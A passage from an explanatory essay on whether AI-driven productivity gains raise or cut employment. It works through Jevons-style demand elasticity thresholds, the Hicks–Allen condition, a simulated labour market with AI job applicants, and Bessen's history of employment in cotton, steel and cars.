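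*AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) separates the question of whether an innovation will increase demand for a company's products from the questions of whether this will increase the company's demand for workers, and for which workers and where. In its example of driverless grocery delivery, households order more deliveries, so shops hire more people to pick items off the shelves. Households do not buy many more groceries, because they can only eat so much, and the extra deliveries create no work for drivers.

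Employment in an occupation can also grow while its wages fall. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Employment of inventory clerks grew by 175 per cent, but their wages fell by 13 per cent as the job became open to more people. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent, while their wages rose by 39 per cent as the job became more specialised. Only those who were still accounting clerks at the end received the higher wage.

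### Employment as output times labour per unit

Output and employment in a sector are linked by an identity:

employment = output × labour per unit

This calculation has the same form as Jevons's arithmetic for the coal a trade burns. Employment here means total hours worked, so the number of people with jobs also depends on how many hours each of them works.

An identity explains nothing because it is true by definition, but it does show how much output must grow to keep employment constant. If labour per unit falls by a fifth, output must rise by a quarter. If it falls by half, output must double. On his blog Continuations, Albert Wenger calculates that a 90 per cent fall requires ten times the output, and he thinks this is clearly not going to happen for many products. The required output rises much faster as labour per unit approaches zero. Increasing the reduction from 90 to 95 per cent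 removes only another twentieth of the original labour, but it raises the required output from ten to twenty times the original level.

One of Wenger's readers replied that tenfold growth is quite plausible in law, where the cost of litigation keeps most disputes from reaching trial. Arachne's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence* argues more generally that demand is usually much more elastic than people think, and that today's consumption of legal services, writing and video would have astounded earlier generations. But those generations were also poorer, so, as with Scottish iron, the growth in consumption doesn't show how much was due to lower prices.

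### Whether labour is the coal or the horse

The journalist Annie Lowrey expressed the choice between two readings of the analogy in a question that DeLong (2026) takes up in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*: "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" Steam engines greatly increased the demand for coal, but James Watt sold his engines by telling mine owners how many horses each could replace, which is why engineers still measure power in horsepower. By Lowrey's figures, American farms had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 700,000 a century later.

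| | Labour as the coal | AI as the coal |
|---|---|---|
| Resource that people use more efficiently | Hours of human work | Chips and electricity |
| Source of the gain | AI tools that speed up workers | Better models and hardware |
| What grows if the paradox holds | Total hours of human work | Total computing |
| Position of the worker | The resource itself | The hand work, or the horse, that the machine replaces |

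Both readings are coherent, but evidence for one does not support the other. For example, growth in token use is not by itself a reason to expect growth in jobs.

DeLong expects occupations that AI can complement, such as software engineering and some kinds of medicine and design, to resemble coal in the short to medium run. Over longer periods, he thinks any bundle of tasks may become "horse-like" as people's needs are met and machines improve.

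### When labour is the only cost

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the simplest condition under which better technology raises employment, using the example of cloth. Suppose labour is the only input and an hour of work produces *A* yards. Competition keeps the price of a yard equal to its labour cost, which is the wage divided by *A*. If the wage stays the same, a 1 per cent rise in *A* lowers the price by about 1 per cent. The formula for fuel and driving then applies, with labour in place of fuel and *e* as the price elasticity of demand for cloth:

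change in employment = (*e* − 1) per cent, for each 1 per cent gain in productivity

The *threshold elasticity* is the price elasticity of demand above which an innovation raises employment in the sector that adopts it. In Bessen's model, which covers labour-augmenting technology, the threshold is 1. He sets aside cases where machines replace people completely, which his earlier work had found to be rare. The elasticity of demand can change as a product becomes cheaper, so a sector may be above the threshold in one period and below it in another.

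Many discussions of AI use this threshold of 1 as a general rule. Imas illustrates it in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day, until a new technology lets each make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, one worker can make them all and the other nine lose their jobs. If demand is elastic, the firm hires more workers.

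How much sales and employment change depends on labour's share of the cost of a product. Suppose a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day, their productivity rises tenfold, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. If labour is the only cost, the price falls to a tenth of its old level, sales rise from 10 to about 316 a day, and the firm needs 32 workers. If labour is only half the cost, and the chips and plastic that make up the other half cost the same as before, the price falls to just 55 per cent of its old level. Sales then rise to about 25 a day, and the firm needs only two or three workers. Employment more than triples in the first case and falls by three-quarters in the second.

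### The threshold when machines take over part of the work

A more general formula has to allow for costs other than labour, for the cost of the machines, and for sellers who keep some of the saving. Take a product whose price and unit cost are both 1 before automation, and let:

- *s* be the share of labour in the cost;
- *a* be the share of labour per unit that automation removes;
- *c* be the cost of the machines, as a fraction of the cost of the labour they replace;
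- *ρ* be the *pass-through*, the share of the cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price.

The effect on employment follows in five steps:

1. Labour costs *s* per unit, and automation removes *sa* of this.
2. The machines cost *csa*, which leaves a net saving of *sa*(1 − *c*).
3. Buyers receive a share *ρ* of the saving, so the price falls to *P* = 1 − *ρsa*(1 − *c*).
4. If the elasticity *e* is constant, sales grow by a factor of *P*^(−*e*).
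5. Each unit needs only (1 − *a*) times as much labour, so employment is (1 − *a*) × *P*^(−*e*) times its old level.

Employment rises only if this last figure is above 1, which requires:

*e* > ln(1/(1 − *a*)) / ln(1/*P*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how much output has to grow, and the bottom measures how far the price has fallen. The right-hand side is the threshold elasticity.

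This calculation holds the wage, other costs, product quality and buyers' incomes fixed, and it is not an estimate for any actual industry. The results below assume that labour is 60 per cent of the cost (*s* = 0.6).

| Labour removed (*a*) | Relative cost of machines (*c*) | Pass-through (*ρ*) | New price | Output needed to keep employment level | Threshold elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
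| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 times | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 | 2 times | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 times | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.57 | 10 times | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | No amount is enough | No finite value |

Even with free machines and full pass-through, the threshold is nearly 2, because the 40 per cent of the cost that is not labour does not fall. If machines were free and labour were the whole cost, the formula would give Bessen's threshold of 1 for any *a* below 1. When very little is automated, the threshold is about 1/(*ρs*(1 − *c*)), or 2.1 if machines cost a fifth as much as labour. This corresponds to the condition for backfire in driving.

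Demand with an elasticity of 2 would count as highly elastic by most standards. If AI replaces half the labour needed per unit, at a fifth of that labour's cost, the price falls by 24 per cent and sales rise by 73 per cent, but employment still falls by 13 per cent. Consumption of AI also rises, since the sector used none before. If AI replaces 90 per cent of the labour at the same relative cost, sales triple and employment falls by 69 per cent.

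In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described that degree of automation more hopefully. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes him as saying that if you automate 90 per cent of a job, "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". For everyone to stay fully employed on that remaining tenth, output must grow tenfold, or the tenth itself must expand. On the assumptions in the table, lower prices alone would increase output tenfold only if the elasticity were at least 4.1.

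When automation is complete, as in the last row, there is no finite threshold. Employment therefore depends heavily on whether people still do some of the tasks, which is a separate matter from demand.

Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers are particularly bad for employment in the sector. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, discuss such "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just good enough to take over a task but saves little money. Suppose machines cost 90 per cent as much as the labour they replace and again remove half of it. The price falls by only 3 per cent, so the threshold rises to about 23, and almost any real sector would lose jobs.

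Rankings of occupations by "exposure" to AI, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up, are at best a rough guide to *a*. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages, and warns against inferring the change in employment from a machine's productivity. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* calls exposure alone "too blunt". For more than 900 American occupations, it combines exposure with two other measures, the need for a human and the elasticity of demand. This covers more of the relevant factors, but the threshold also depends on labour's share of the cost, the price of the machines and the pass-through.

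### When firms choose how much to automate

The formula takes the amount of automation as given. In practice firms decide how much to automate, and they automate more when machines become cheaper. The British economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen analysed this choice in the 1930s. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, sets out the result for an industry that uses only labour and machines, where *s* is again labour's share of the cost. A 1 per cent fall in the price of machines has two effects:

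- The *scale effect*: the cost of the product falls by (1 − *s*) per cent, buyers want *e*(1 − *s*) per cent more of it, and the industry needs more labour in the same proportion.
- The *substitution effect*: firms use more machines and less labour for each unit, which reduces their need for labour by *σ*(1 − *s*) per cent, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines.

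Adding them together gives the *Hicks–Allen condition*:

change in employment = (1 − *s*)(*e* − *σ*) per cent, for each 1 per cent fall in the price of machines

Cheaper machines raise employment only if the elasticity of demand for the product (*e*) exceeds the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines (*σ*). If labour makes up 60 per cent of costs and machines the rest, a 1 per cent fall in the price of machines raises employment by 0.4 per cent when *e* is 1.5 and *σ* is 0.5. It reduces employment by 0.4 per cent when *e* is 0.5 and *σ* is 1.5.

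The number 1 has no special importance in this condition. If every machine needs its own operator and firms cannot change the proportions, *σ* is zero, and employment rises even if demand is quite inelastic. If machines can easily do the whole job, employment may not rise even if buyers respond very strongly.

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, conclude that the paradox extends to an occupation when demand for its work is price-elastic and technology cannot easily replace its workers. In their example, analysts write reports using software that doubles in efficiency, while the number of analysts and the amount of software stay the same. Output rises from 10 reports to 13.3 if *σ* is 0.5, and to 14.8 if *σ* is 5. The upgrade raises output more when software can readily do the analysts' work. But under the Hicks–Allen condition, firms would hire more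 analysts only if the elasticity of demand for reports exceeded *σ*, so it would have to exceed 5 in that case, compared with 0.5 in the other.

The result requires that doubling all inputs doubles output, that firms compete, and that they can hire any number of workers at the going wage. It applies to an industry, not to a whole economy. Hamermesh points out that if an economy is already producing all it can at full employment, its output cannot grow in response to cheaper machines, so only the substitution effect remains. Wages would then have to adjust.

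Economists disagree about the size of *σ*. Hamermesh's survey found that, with output held constant, a 10 per cent rise in wages reduces employment by 1.5 to 5 per cent in the long run. In the two-input model, the percentage fall in employment for each 1 per cent rise in wages equals (1 − *s*)*σ*, so if labour makes up 60 per cent of costs, *σ* is between about 0.4 and 1.25. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that more recent estimates also fall on both sides of 1, largely because of differences in method. It adds that the estimates combine too many kinds of machinery to show how readily AI replaces labour.

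There is also little reason to expect *σ* to stay the same. *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (2025) lets it vary over time in a model of how AI development leads to the replacement of labour. An estimate made before software could draft a usable contract is a poor guide to the value of *σ* afterwards.

The arrival of AI also differs from a fall in the price of existing machines. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish between equipment that gets better at tasks machines already do and automation that takes new tasks away from people. In their multi-sector model, a fall in a sector's price raises demand for its workers only if buyers switch between sectors more readily than producers switch between tasks, and they assume the opposite in their main calculations. Automation also directly removes workers from tasks, which a cheaper version of an old machine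 does not do.

### Market power, regulation and quality

Pass-through depends on competition, as Jevons's blast-furnace sequence did. According to economics lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), free entry brings the price down to the cost of production in the long run, and demand at that price determines the size of the industry. There is good historical evidence for this in some trades. Bessen reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold between 1810 and 2011, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell roughly a thousandfold. In steel, output per hour rose more than a hundredfold from 1860 to 2011, and prices fell by a similar proportion. Pass-through was close to complete, but the changes took 150 years or more. A worker whose employer adopts AI this year may wait a long time for competition to lower prices.

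Wenger points out that a monopolist can keep the saving as profit, and that many markets today are highly concentrated. How much a monopolist keeps depends on customer demand. If demand follows a straight line and each extra unit costs the same to produce, the monopolist earns the most by passing on exactly half of any saving. In the earlier table, a pass-through of one half raised the threshold from 2.53 to 5.4. But if the monopolist adds a constant percentage to its costs, its price falls by the same percentage as its costs, and the threshold is no higher than under competition. Market power therefore harms employment most when margins widen as costs fall.

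A company that adopts AI before its rivals can cut its price, take their customers and hire more people, even if the industry as a whole needs fewer. This is because demand for one company's product can be much more elastic than demand for the product in general. The textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* gives the example of carpets, and the same was true for companies hosting the same AI model on OpenRouter. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* cites research in which firms that invested in AI expanded their sales and employment. This is evidence about those firms, but it doesn't show whether their sectors were above or below the threshold.

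Regulation can limit how much labour firms remove. *Labor Demand Elasticities* cites union contracts that set a minimum crew for each locomotive and a New York law that requires a lifeguard at every public swimming pool. Such rules keep labour per unit from falling, so demand for workers grows with output. But over time employers can reduce the number of units a rule covers. Railways can run longer trains with fewer locomotives, and cities can build fewer, larger pools. A rule that a lawyer must sign every contract would preserve very little work if a lawyer could approve in a minute what had once taken a day to draft.

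Other rules stop output from growing. DeLong includes the absence of heavy regulation among the conditions for the Jevons paradox, since cheaper production does not lead to more consumption if the law limits what firms may sell. The same body of rules can require a qualified person for each case and restrict who may take cases. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists customer preferences, regulation, the relative cost of AI and the quality of its output among the influences on how far firms replace labour. Where customers are willing to pay for human service, firms may keep human workers even if a machine is cheaper.

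Improvements in quality help employment by increasing demand at any given price. Bessen mentions better products, customisation and faster delivery as well as lower prices. In the earlier example of a sector with an elasticity of 2, automation removed half of the labour and sales rose by 73 per cent. If better quality raised sales by a further 16 per cent, employment would return to its old level. If automation removed 90 per cent of the labour, quality improvements would have to more than triple sales on top of the increase from lower prices. That is conceivable for a service that most people have never been able to buy, but much less likely for an established one.

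Improving quality can also add labour to each unit. *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can give more time to a client's aims and the strategy of the case. If the lawyer puts half of the saved hours back into the same case, labour per unit falls by half as much as the technology would allow, so demand doesn't have to grow as much to maintain employment. But those hours cost money, so the price also falls by less. This preserves employment only if clients value the extra attention enough to pay for it.

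Higher consumption may instead increase demand for other kinds of workers. *AI and Shared Prosperity* considers a company that replaces human customer support with a chatbot. Its products become slightly cheaper, and it starts to offer support where it had none, such as a pop-up that greets visitors to its website. The company may sell more and hire somewhat more people of every kind, without much effect on the number of support agents.

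### A simulated labour market with AI applicants

These formulas compare a sector before and after a change, but don't describe how people lose jobs and find new ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that standard models of automation assume displaced workers move smoothly into other work, when in reality they may face long searches and have the wrong skills. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which workers have to search for jobs and AI systems compete with them as applicants.

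The simulated market has 300 human workers and 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. Wages are fixed, and an AI system costs 70 per cent of a human wage. Humans find openings slowly, at a rate set by a standard formula for matching workers with vacancies, whereas every unplaced AI system sees all the openings immediately and applies to five firms in each period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. They dismiss a worker when an adequate AI system is available and the saving in wages over the next 12 periods would exceed the cost of the dismissal. They also add positions when they expect the extra sales to pay for them, and whether the sales would do so depends on the elasticity of demand.

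Fofanah ran each version of the market 30 times, with different random seeds, and compared it with the same market without AI.

| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | 95 per cent interval | Fall in human employment (workers) | Positions without AI | Positions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 to 8.0 | 21.6 | 245 | 291 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 12.2 | 250 | 312 |
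| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.2 | 2.2 | 263 | 349 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 277 | 367 |

In every case, firms expand and AI ends up with about a third of all employment, but the effect on people varies. At an elasticity of 2, there are a quarter more positions than there would have been without AI, but 12 fewer people have jobs. The rise in unemployment is too small to distinguish from zero only at an elasticity of 8, and AI does not raise human employment at any elasticity.

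This last result depends heavily on how the model defines a job. A human or a sufficiently capable AI system can fill any position, and no position needs both. In the Hicks–Allen condition, this means the elasticity of substitution is very high, so even highly elastic demand does not give people more work than before. A model in which AI systems needed human supervisors could produce a different result. The elasticities also describe demand for one firm's product, which, as with carpets, is more elastic than demand for a whole industry's product. An elasticity of 4 or 8 might be realistic for a firm with many close rivals, but it would be extraordinary for an industry.

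The simulation also shows how workers can lose out without many layoffs. At an elasticity of 2, firms dismissed about 22 people in each run, and 94 per cent of them found work again at some point. When Fofanah made dismissal too expensive to be worthwhile, AI still reduced human employment by 5 workers, because firms used it to fill openings that would otherwise have gone to people. In such a market, laws against dismissal would protect people who already have jobs but would do little for people looking for work.

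Unemployment rose by 9.2 points when AI cost as much as a human worker, compared with 4.1 points when AI was cheaper. Firms dismissed nobody in the more expensive case, but they saved no money that could pay for expansion, and AI systems still filled many of the openings. This resembles so-so automation, in which workers lose tasks and lower prices attract few new customers. The result also depends on the assumption that AI systems apply for jobs in unlimited numbers, even when hiring them saves nothing, which few employers today would recognise.

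Fofanah describes the parameters as stylised and says that the results "put no numbers on real markets". In the model, wages cannot fall to keep people employed, and a single score represents everything an AI system can do. The simulation is best read as showing that a market can add positions and use a great deal of AI while employing fewer people.

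## Why employment in cotton, steel and cars rose and then fell

In the formulas so far, the price elasticity of demand is a fixed number, but it can change greatly as a product becomes cheaper. American makers of cotton cloth, steel and cars raised their output per hour for generations. Employment in these industries also grew for many decades, then fell while productivity kept rising. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in the mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the steelworks.

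James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, explains both the rise and the fall by a change in demand. He points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so the pace of technology is a poor explanation. It also doesn't explain why the factories gained workers in the nineteenth century while farming's share of employment fell, since output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year in cotton and steel and by about 2.4 per cent in grain.

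### Demand as a ranking of uses

In 1844 the French engineer Jules Dupuit observed that buyers value the same good differently in different uses. If stone becomes cheaper, people who already build with it save money, but others start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. Bessen applies this to cloth:

1. Each use of cloth has a value to the buyer. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal, and curtains much less.
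2. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price.
3. A better loom lets a worker make more cloth per hour, and competition brings the price down in proportion.
4. At the lower price, people also buy cloth for uses that were not quite worth it before.
5. Employment rises if these extra uses increase sales by a larger factor than output per hour has increased.

The elasticity depends on how much cloth the extra uses need compared with how much people already buy. If *f*(*p*) is the density of uses worth about *p*, and 1 − *F*(*p*) is the share of all potential demand that is worth more than *p*, then:

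*e* = *p* × *f*(*p*) / (1 − *F*(*p*))

When cloth is expensive, people buy very little of it, so even a few new uses raise consumption by a large percentage. Once it is cheap, they already buy it for most purposes, and a further 10 per cent price cut saves them only a few cents. According to Bessen, the average American adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century. By the middle of the twentieth, most people had full closets and also used cloth for curtains and upholstery.

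### A worked example

The mathematics is simplest if the density of uses falls exponentially as their value rises. At price *p*, people then buy a share exp(−λ*p*) of the cloth they would take if it were free, where λ sets how quickly demand shrinks as the price rises. The elasticity is simply λ*p*. If labour is the only cost, the price is the wage *w* divided by output per hour *A*, so:

employment is proportional to exp(−λ*w*/*A*) / *A*

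The following figures assume that λ*w* is 4 and that the wage stays the same.

| Output per hour (*A*) | Elasticity | Share of maximum demand that people buy | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 0.018 |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 0.068 |
| 4 | 1 | 37% | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.076 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.049 |

Productivity doubles from each row to the next, but employment first rises fivefold and then falls by nearly half. Employment peaks when the elasticity passes 1, which happens here when *A* equals λ*w*.

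When employment peaks, people buy only 37 per cent of the cloth they would take if it were free. The essay *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes automation as a way to make the same amount with fewer workers once buyers reach diminishing returns. In this example, the job losses start much earlier. Between the third row and the last, output more than doubles while employment falls by 47 per cent. An industry can therefore start to shed workers while it is growing quickly and much of the demand is still unmet.

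Bessen proves that the elasticity also falls from above 1 to below 1 if the values follow a normal, lognormal or uniform distribution. But the eventual fall in employment only requires that there is a maximum amount of cloth people would take even for free. Labour is the only cost in the model, so the industry's total wages equal its customers' total spending. With such a maximum, spending must shrink towards zero as the price does, and so must employment at a given wage. The model assumes this maximum, so it isn't evidence that one exists. The historical data can help to establish how close each industry was to it.

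### Estimates from two centuries of data

Productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, which implies that the industry used a little over three times as much labour. If prices fell in line with productivity and nothing else affected consumption, the average price elasticity of demand over the century was about 1.35.

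Bessen assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and fitted it to consumption per person in each industry. To do this, Bessen estimated the maximum demand, the typical value of a use, and how widely the values are spread. The table combines the elasticities with the productivity growth and goodness of fit reported in Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*. R-squared is the share of the variation in consumption that the fitted curve accounts for.

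| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Productivity growth per year | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% | 0.993 |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% | 0.982 |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% | 0.984 |

The cotton figure for 1810 is a slight extrapolation from data that start in 1820, though the economic historian Robert Zevin had earlier guessed at a similar elasticity of about 2.5. Each period of growth began with an invention: the power loom (adopted by American mills in 1814), Henry Bessemer's steelmaking process (1856) and Ford's assembly line (1913).

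Employment grew faster in cars than in cotton, even though productivity in cars grew only about half as fast. In Bessen's estimates, people differed much less in how much they valued cars than in how much they valued cloth, so a given fall in price brought in many more buyers.

### What the close fit can show

To predict employment, Bessen multiplied the fitted consumption per person by the population, adjusted for imports, and divided by actual output per worker. The predictions follow actual employment closely except during the Great Depression, the Second World War and, in textiles and steel, the most recent decades.

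The model's fit to employment is weaker evidence than it looks. Output per worker is output divided by employment, so any curve that matches consumption will also roughly match employment. The fit to consumption is the real test, but once all the data are in, a flexible curve can easily match a series that climbs and then levels off. The estimated maximum for consumption is also uncertain. For cotton it is 133 yards of cloth per person a year when Bessen uses productivity to explain consumption, and 184 yards, with a standard error of 49, when he uses prices relative to wages. For steel, the same change nearly doubles the maximum. A mill owner in 1850 could not have used the model to predict when employment would peak, because nobody had yet seen demand level off. The same problem applies to forecasts for services that AI is only starting to make cheaper.

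Population growth also explains some of the rise in employment. If productivity grows by 3 per cent a year and the population by 2 per cent, employment keeps rising as long as the elasticity of demand is above one-third. A growing population can therefore delay the peak in employment until decades after the elasticity has fallen below 1. Shorter working hours also raise the number of workers needed. Both effects are too slow to make much difference in a market that changes within a few years.

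The effects of lower prices and higher incomes are harder to separate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues present Bessen's result as mainly about incomes. They say richer households may not want more cars or fridges but do want more health care. Bessen argues that prices were often far more important. His evidence is that GDP per person rose 30-fold between 1810 and 2011, far less than the 800-fold gain in cotton's output per hour.

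But if wages rose about 30-fold after inflation, such a gain would make cloth only about 27 times cheaper in real terms under Bessen's model. The thousandfold fall in price that he reports fits the model only as a fall relative to wages. By this calculation, rising incomes did about as much as falling prices to make cloth affordable, and for steel they did more. Bessen assumes that both affect demand equally. He tested this and found no significant difference, but his margins of error were wide. If income mattered more than price, his elasticities overstate how strongly buyers would respond to price cuts from AI.

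The assumption of competitive pricing is better supported in cotton and steel. The correlation between productivity and the ratio of wages to prices was 0.98 in cotton and 0.88 in steel, where the two diverged after 1974 as energy and materials became more expensive. Bessen had no suitable price series for cars, because the official index adjusts for improvements in quality. The elasticity for cars, 6.77, the highest in the table, therefore measures how demand responded to productivity. It is a price elasticity only if car prices moved in step with productivity.

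### Trade and substitutes

Foreign competition caused some of the later job losses. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, estimates how many production jobs would have disappeared from rising productivity and saturated demand alone:

| Industry and period | Jobs lost | Predicted without trade | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, 1950–2011 | 334,000 | 238,000 | 71% |
| Steel, 1950–2011 | 450,000 | 361,000 | 80% |
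| Textiles, 1995–2011 | 104,000 | 36,000 | 35% |

Imported cloth explains little of the remaining loss, since net imports in 2005 equalled only 8.9 per cent of domestic production. The larger problem for the mills was that their customers, American clothing manufacturers, lost sales to foreign competitors who used foreign cloth. Bessen's measure of consumption misses the cloth in imported clothes, so he ended his cotton estimates in 1995. He ended his steel estimates in 1982 for a similar reason.

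The model also assumes that buyers have no close substitute whose price is changing quickly. Bessen argues that the early substitutes, such as wool, iron and carriages, soon became uncompetitive. In Philadelphia in 1820, wool cost 75 cents a pound and cotton sheeting 15 cents. Steel rails were cheaper than iron ones by 1883. American output of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921.

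These examples support his assumption that the rivals were not improving much, but they also show that part of the growth in demand came from customers leaving other trades. In the model, a family that stopped weaving its own wool and bought cotton adds new demand for cloth. When a farmer replaced a wagon with a truck, a wagon-maker lost a sale to the car industry. Employment figures for the growing industry leave out these losses, and they also leave out the hand-loom weavers whose work went to the mills.

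### Bessen's forecast for AI

In 2018, Bessen argued that AI would raise employment in industries with large unmet needs and reduce it where people already had most of what they wanted, but he did not predict the number of jobs. Faster technical change makes employment grow faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. Where AI served the same industries as earlier computer systems, he expected the elasticity of demand to remain similar for 10 or 20 years, "perhaps with a modest decline". Entirely new products might also create demand that nobody could foresee.

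Bessen based this partly on what computers had already done. Software that searches documents for lawsuits, for example, had spread while the number of paralegals grew. He had also tested the model on 227 industries between 1984 and 2007, reasoning that demand for manufactured goods was closer to saturation than demand for services. In his simplest comparison, computer use was associated with an employment loss of about 3 per cent a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1 per cent a year elsewhere, though the gain was not statistically significant.

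Other methods gave different results. When he compared each industry with itself over time, computer use was associated with lower employment both inside and outside manufacturing, but more so inside. Using a method intended to isolate the effect of computers, he found significant employment growth outside manufacturing and no clear effect within it. Manufacturing did worse in every analysis, as the model predicts, but whether computers created jobs elsewhere depends on the method.

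In 2018, Bessen limited his forecast to the next 10 or 20 years because by then demand for financial, health and other services might be saturated, and AI might be able to replace people completely in many more occupations. He thought complete replacement was a distant prospect for most jobs, apart from some driving and warehouse work, because AI failed badly at many of the tasks that people did. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

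The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that technology augments workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, Bessen's formula predicts more jobs, but Fofanah's simulated labour market, where AI could fill any position, lost about 22 human jobs, 13 because firms hired fewer people and 9 because they dismissed workers.

Software is an early test of the forecast. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* describes how quickly Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took over writing code, a task on which companies still judged engineers in 2025. Yet the number of developers has kept growing. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports that output per American developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. Software output grew faster in the later period, by about 9.3 per cent a year, leaving room for roughly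 3 per cent more developers each year.

If lower prices had caused all of this growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.55. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the growth must have come from better products and from firms that would have bought more software anyway. Bessen calls the recent data only suggestive. He also warns that demand for software could saturate, as demand for cloth did, although he expects people to remain necessary for designing and checking software in the near future.

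### When costs fall in years instead of decades

Output per hour in nineteenth-century cotton grew by 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. At that rate, the industry in the worked example would reach peak employment after 47 years and the last row of the table after 94. If output per hour doubled every year, it would reach the peak after two years and the last row after four. Bessen acknowledges that demand stops being elastic sooner when technical change is faster.

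Workers would have much less time to adjust. In the example, employment would fall by 18 per cent in the first year after the peak and by 36 per cent in the next. American textile mills lost an average of about 5 per cent of their production jobs a year between 1950 and 2011, and steelworks about 3 per cent. At those rates, an industry can make much of the reduction by not replacing people who retire or leave. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) is optimistic about automation in general but warns that rapid displacement can overwhelm workers and their communities.

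Large gains in productivity also make today's elasticity a poor guide to employment. Suppose demand for software has an elasticity of 1.55. A 50 per cent gain in productivity would raise employment by 25 per cent if the elasticity stayed constant and by 12 per cent if demand followed the exponential curve. If productivity rose fivefold, employment would grow to 2.4 times its original level with a constant elasticity but fall by 31 per cent on the exponential curve. OpenAI's framework for occupations, which relies partly on demand elasticity, could go out of date quickly if AI cut prices by this much.

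Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, but employment in a market can rise and then fall within a few years only if AI also takes over most of the labour and competition makes firms quickly pass the savings on to customers.

Buyers also need time to find new uses for a cheaper product. American households took generations to fill their closets and furnish their homes with cloth. If the price of a service falls faster than clients can find uses for it, employment may drop at first even where demand would eventually be elastic. New uses can also raise maximum demand, as they have in computing, where prices have fallen for half a century and people still find new uses.

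## What happened to workers in other mechanised trades

In cotton, steel and cars, people kept working alongside the machines while demand changed. In some other trades, demand barely responded to lower prices, or a machine took over the task. Writers on AI often cite five of these cases: farming, hand weaving, the work of horses, bank telling and telephone switching. Popular accounts of several of these cases use figures that don't fit the data.

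### Farming

By Brynjolfsson's figures, the share of American workers employed in farming fell from 40 per cent in about 1900 to less than 2 per cent today. The number of farm workers fell less steeply because the total workforce grew. The United States had about 29 million workers in 1900, so roughly 11.6 million of them worked on farms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts total employment in 2024 at 170.0 million, which implies fewer than 3.4 million farm workers. Their number therefore fell by about 70 per cent or more, compared with at least 95 per cent for their share.

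Population growth hid part of the effect of higher productivity on farm employment. The US population grew from about 76 million in 1900 to about 340 million in 2024. Leaving trade aside, if food per person had stayed the same, farms would have had to produce four and a half times as much with less than a third of the workers. Output per worker would have risen at least fifteenfold. The same gain without population growth would have left fewer than 800,000 farm workers.

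Farming is a good test of demand because people still ran the farms, and competition made millions of producers pass the savings on to buyers. Households ate more meat, which takes more grain to produce, but the increase was far less than fifteenfold.

The fall in the number of farm workers overstates how much labour disappeared from food production. Factories now make the tractors and fertiliser that replaced horses and manure, and they churn butter and preserve fruit, which farm families once did themselves. Farm employment fell much more slowly than employment in the textile mills, by about 1 per cent a year on average, although most of the decline came after 1940. Many farms shrank because the farmer's children took other work.

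### Hand-loom weavers

Mechanisation made British hand-loom weavers prosperous before it ruined them. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the same chain of events caused both:

1. In the 1780s, spinning factories greatly increased the supply of yarn.
2. Turning the yarn into cloth still took a person at a loom, so merchants hired many more hand weavers, and their earnings rose in the 1790s.
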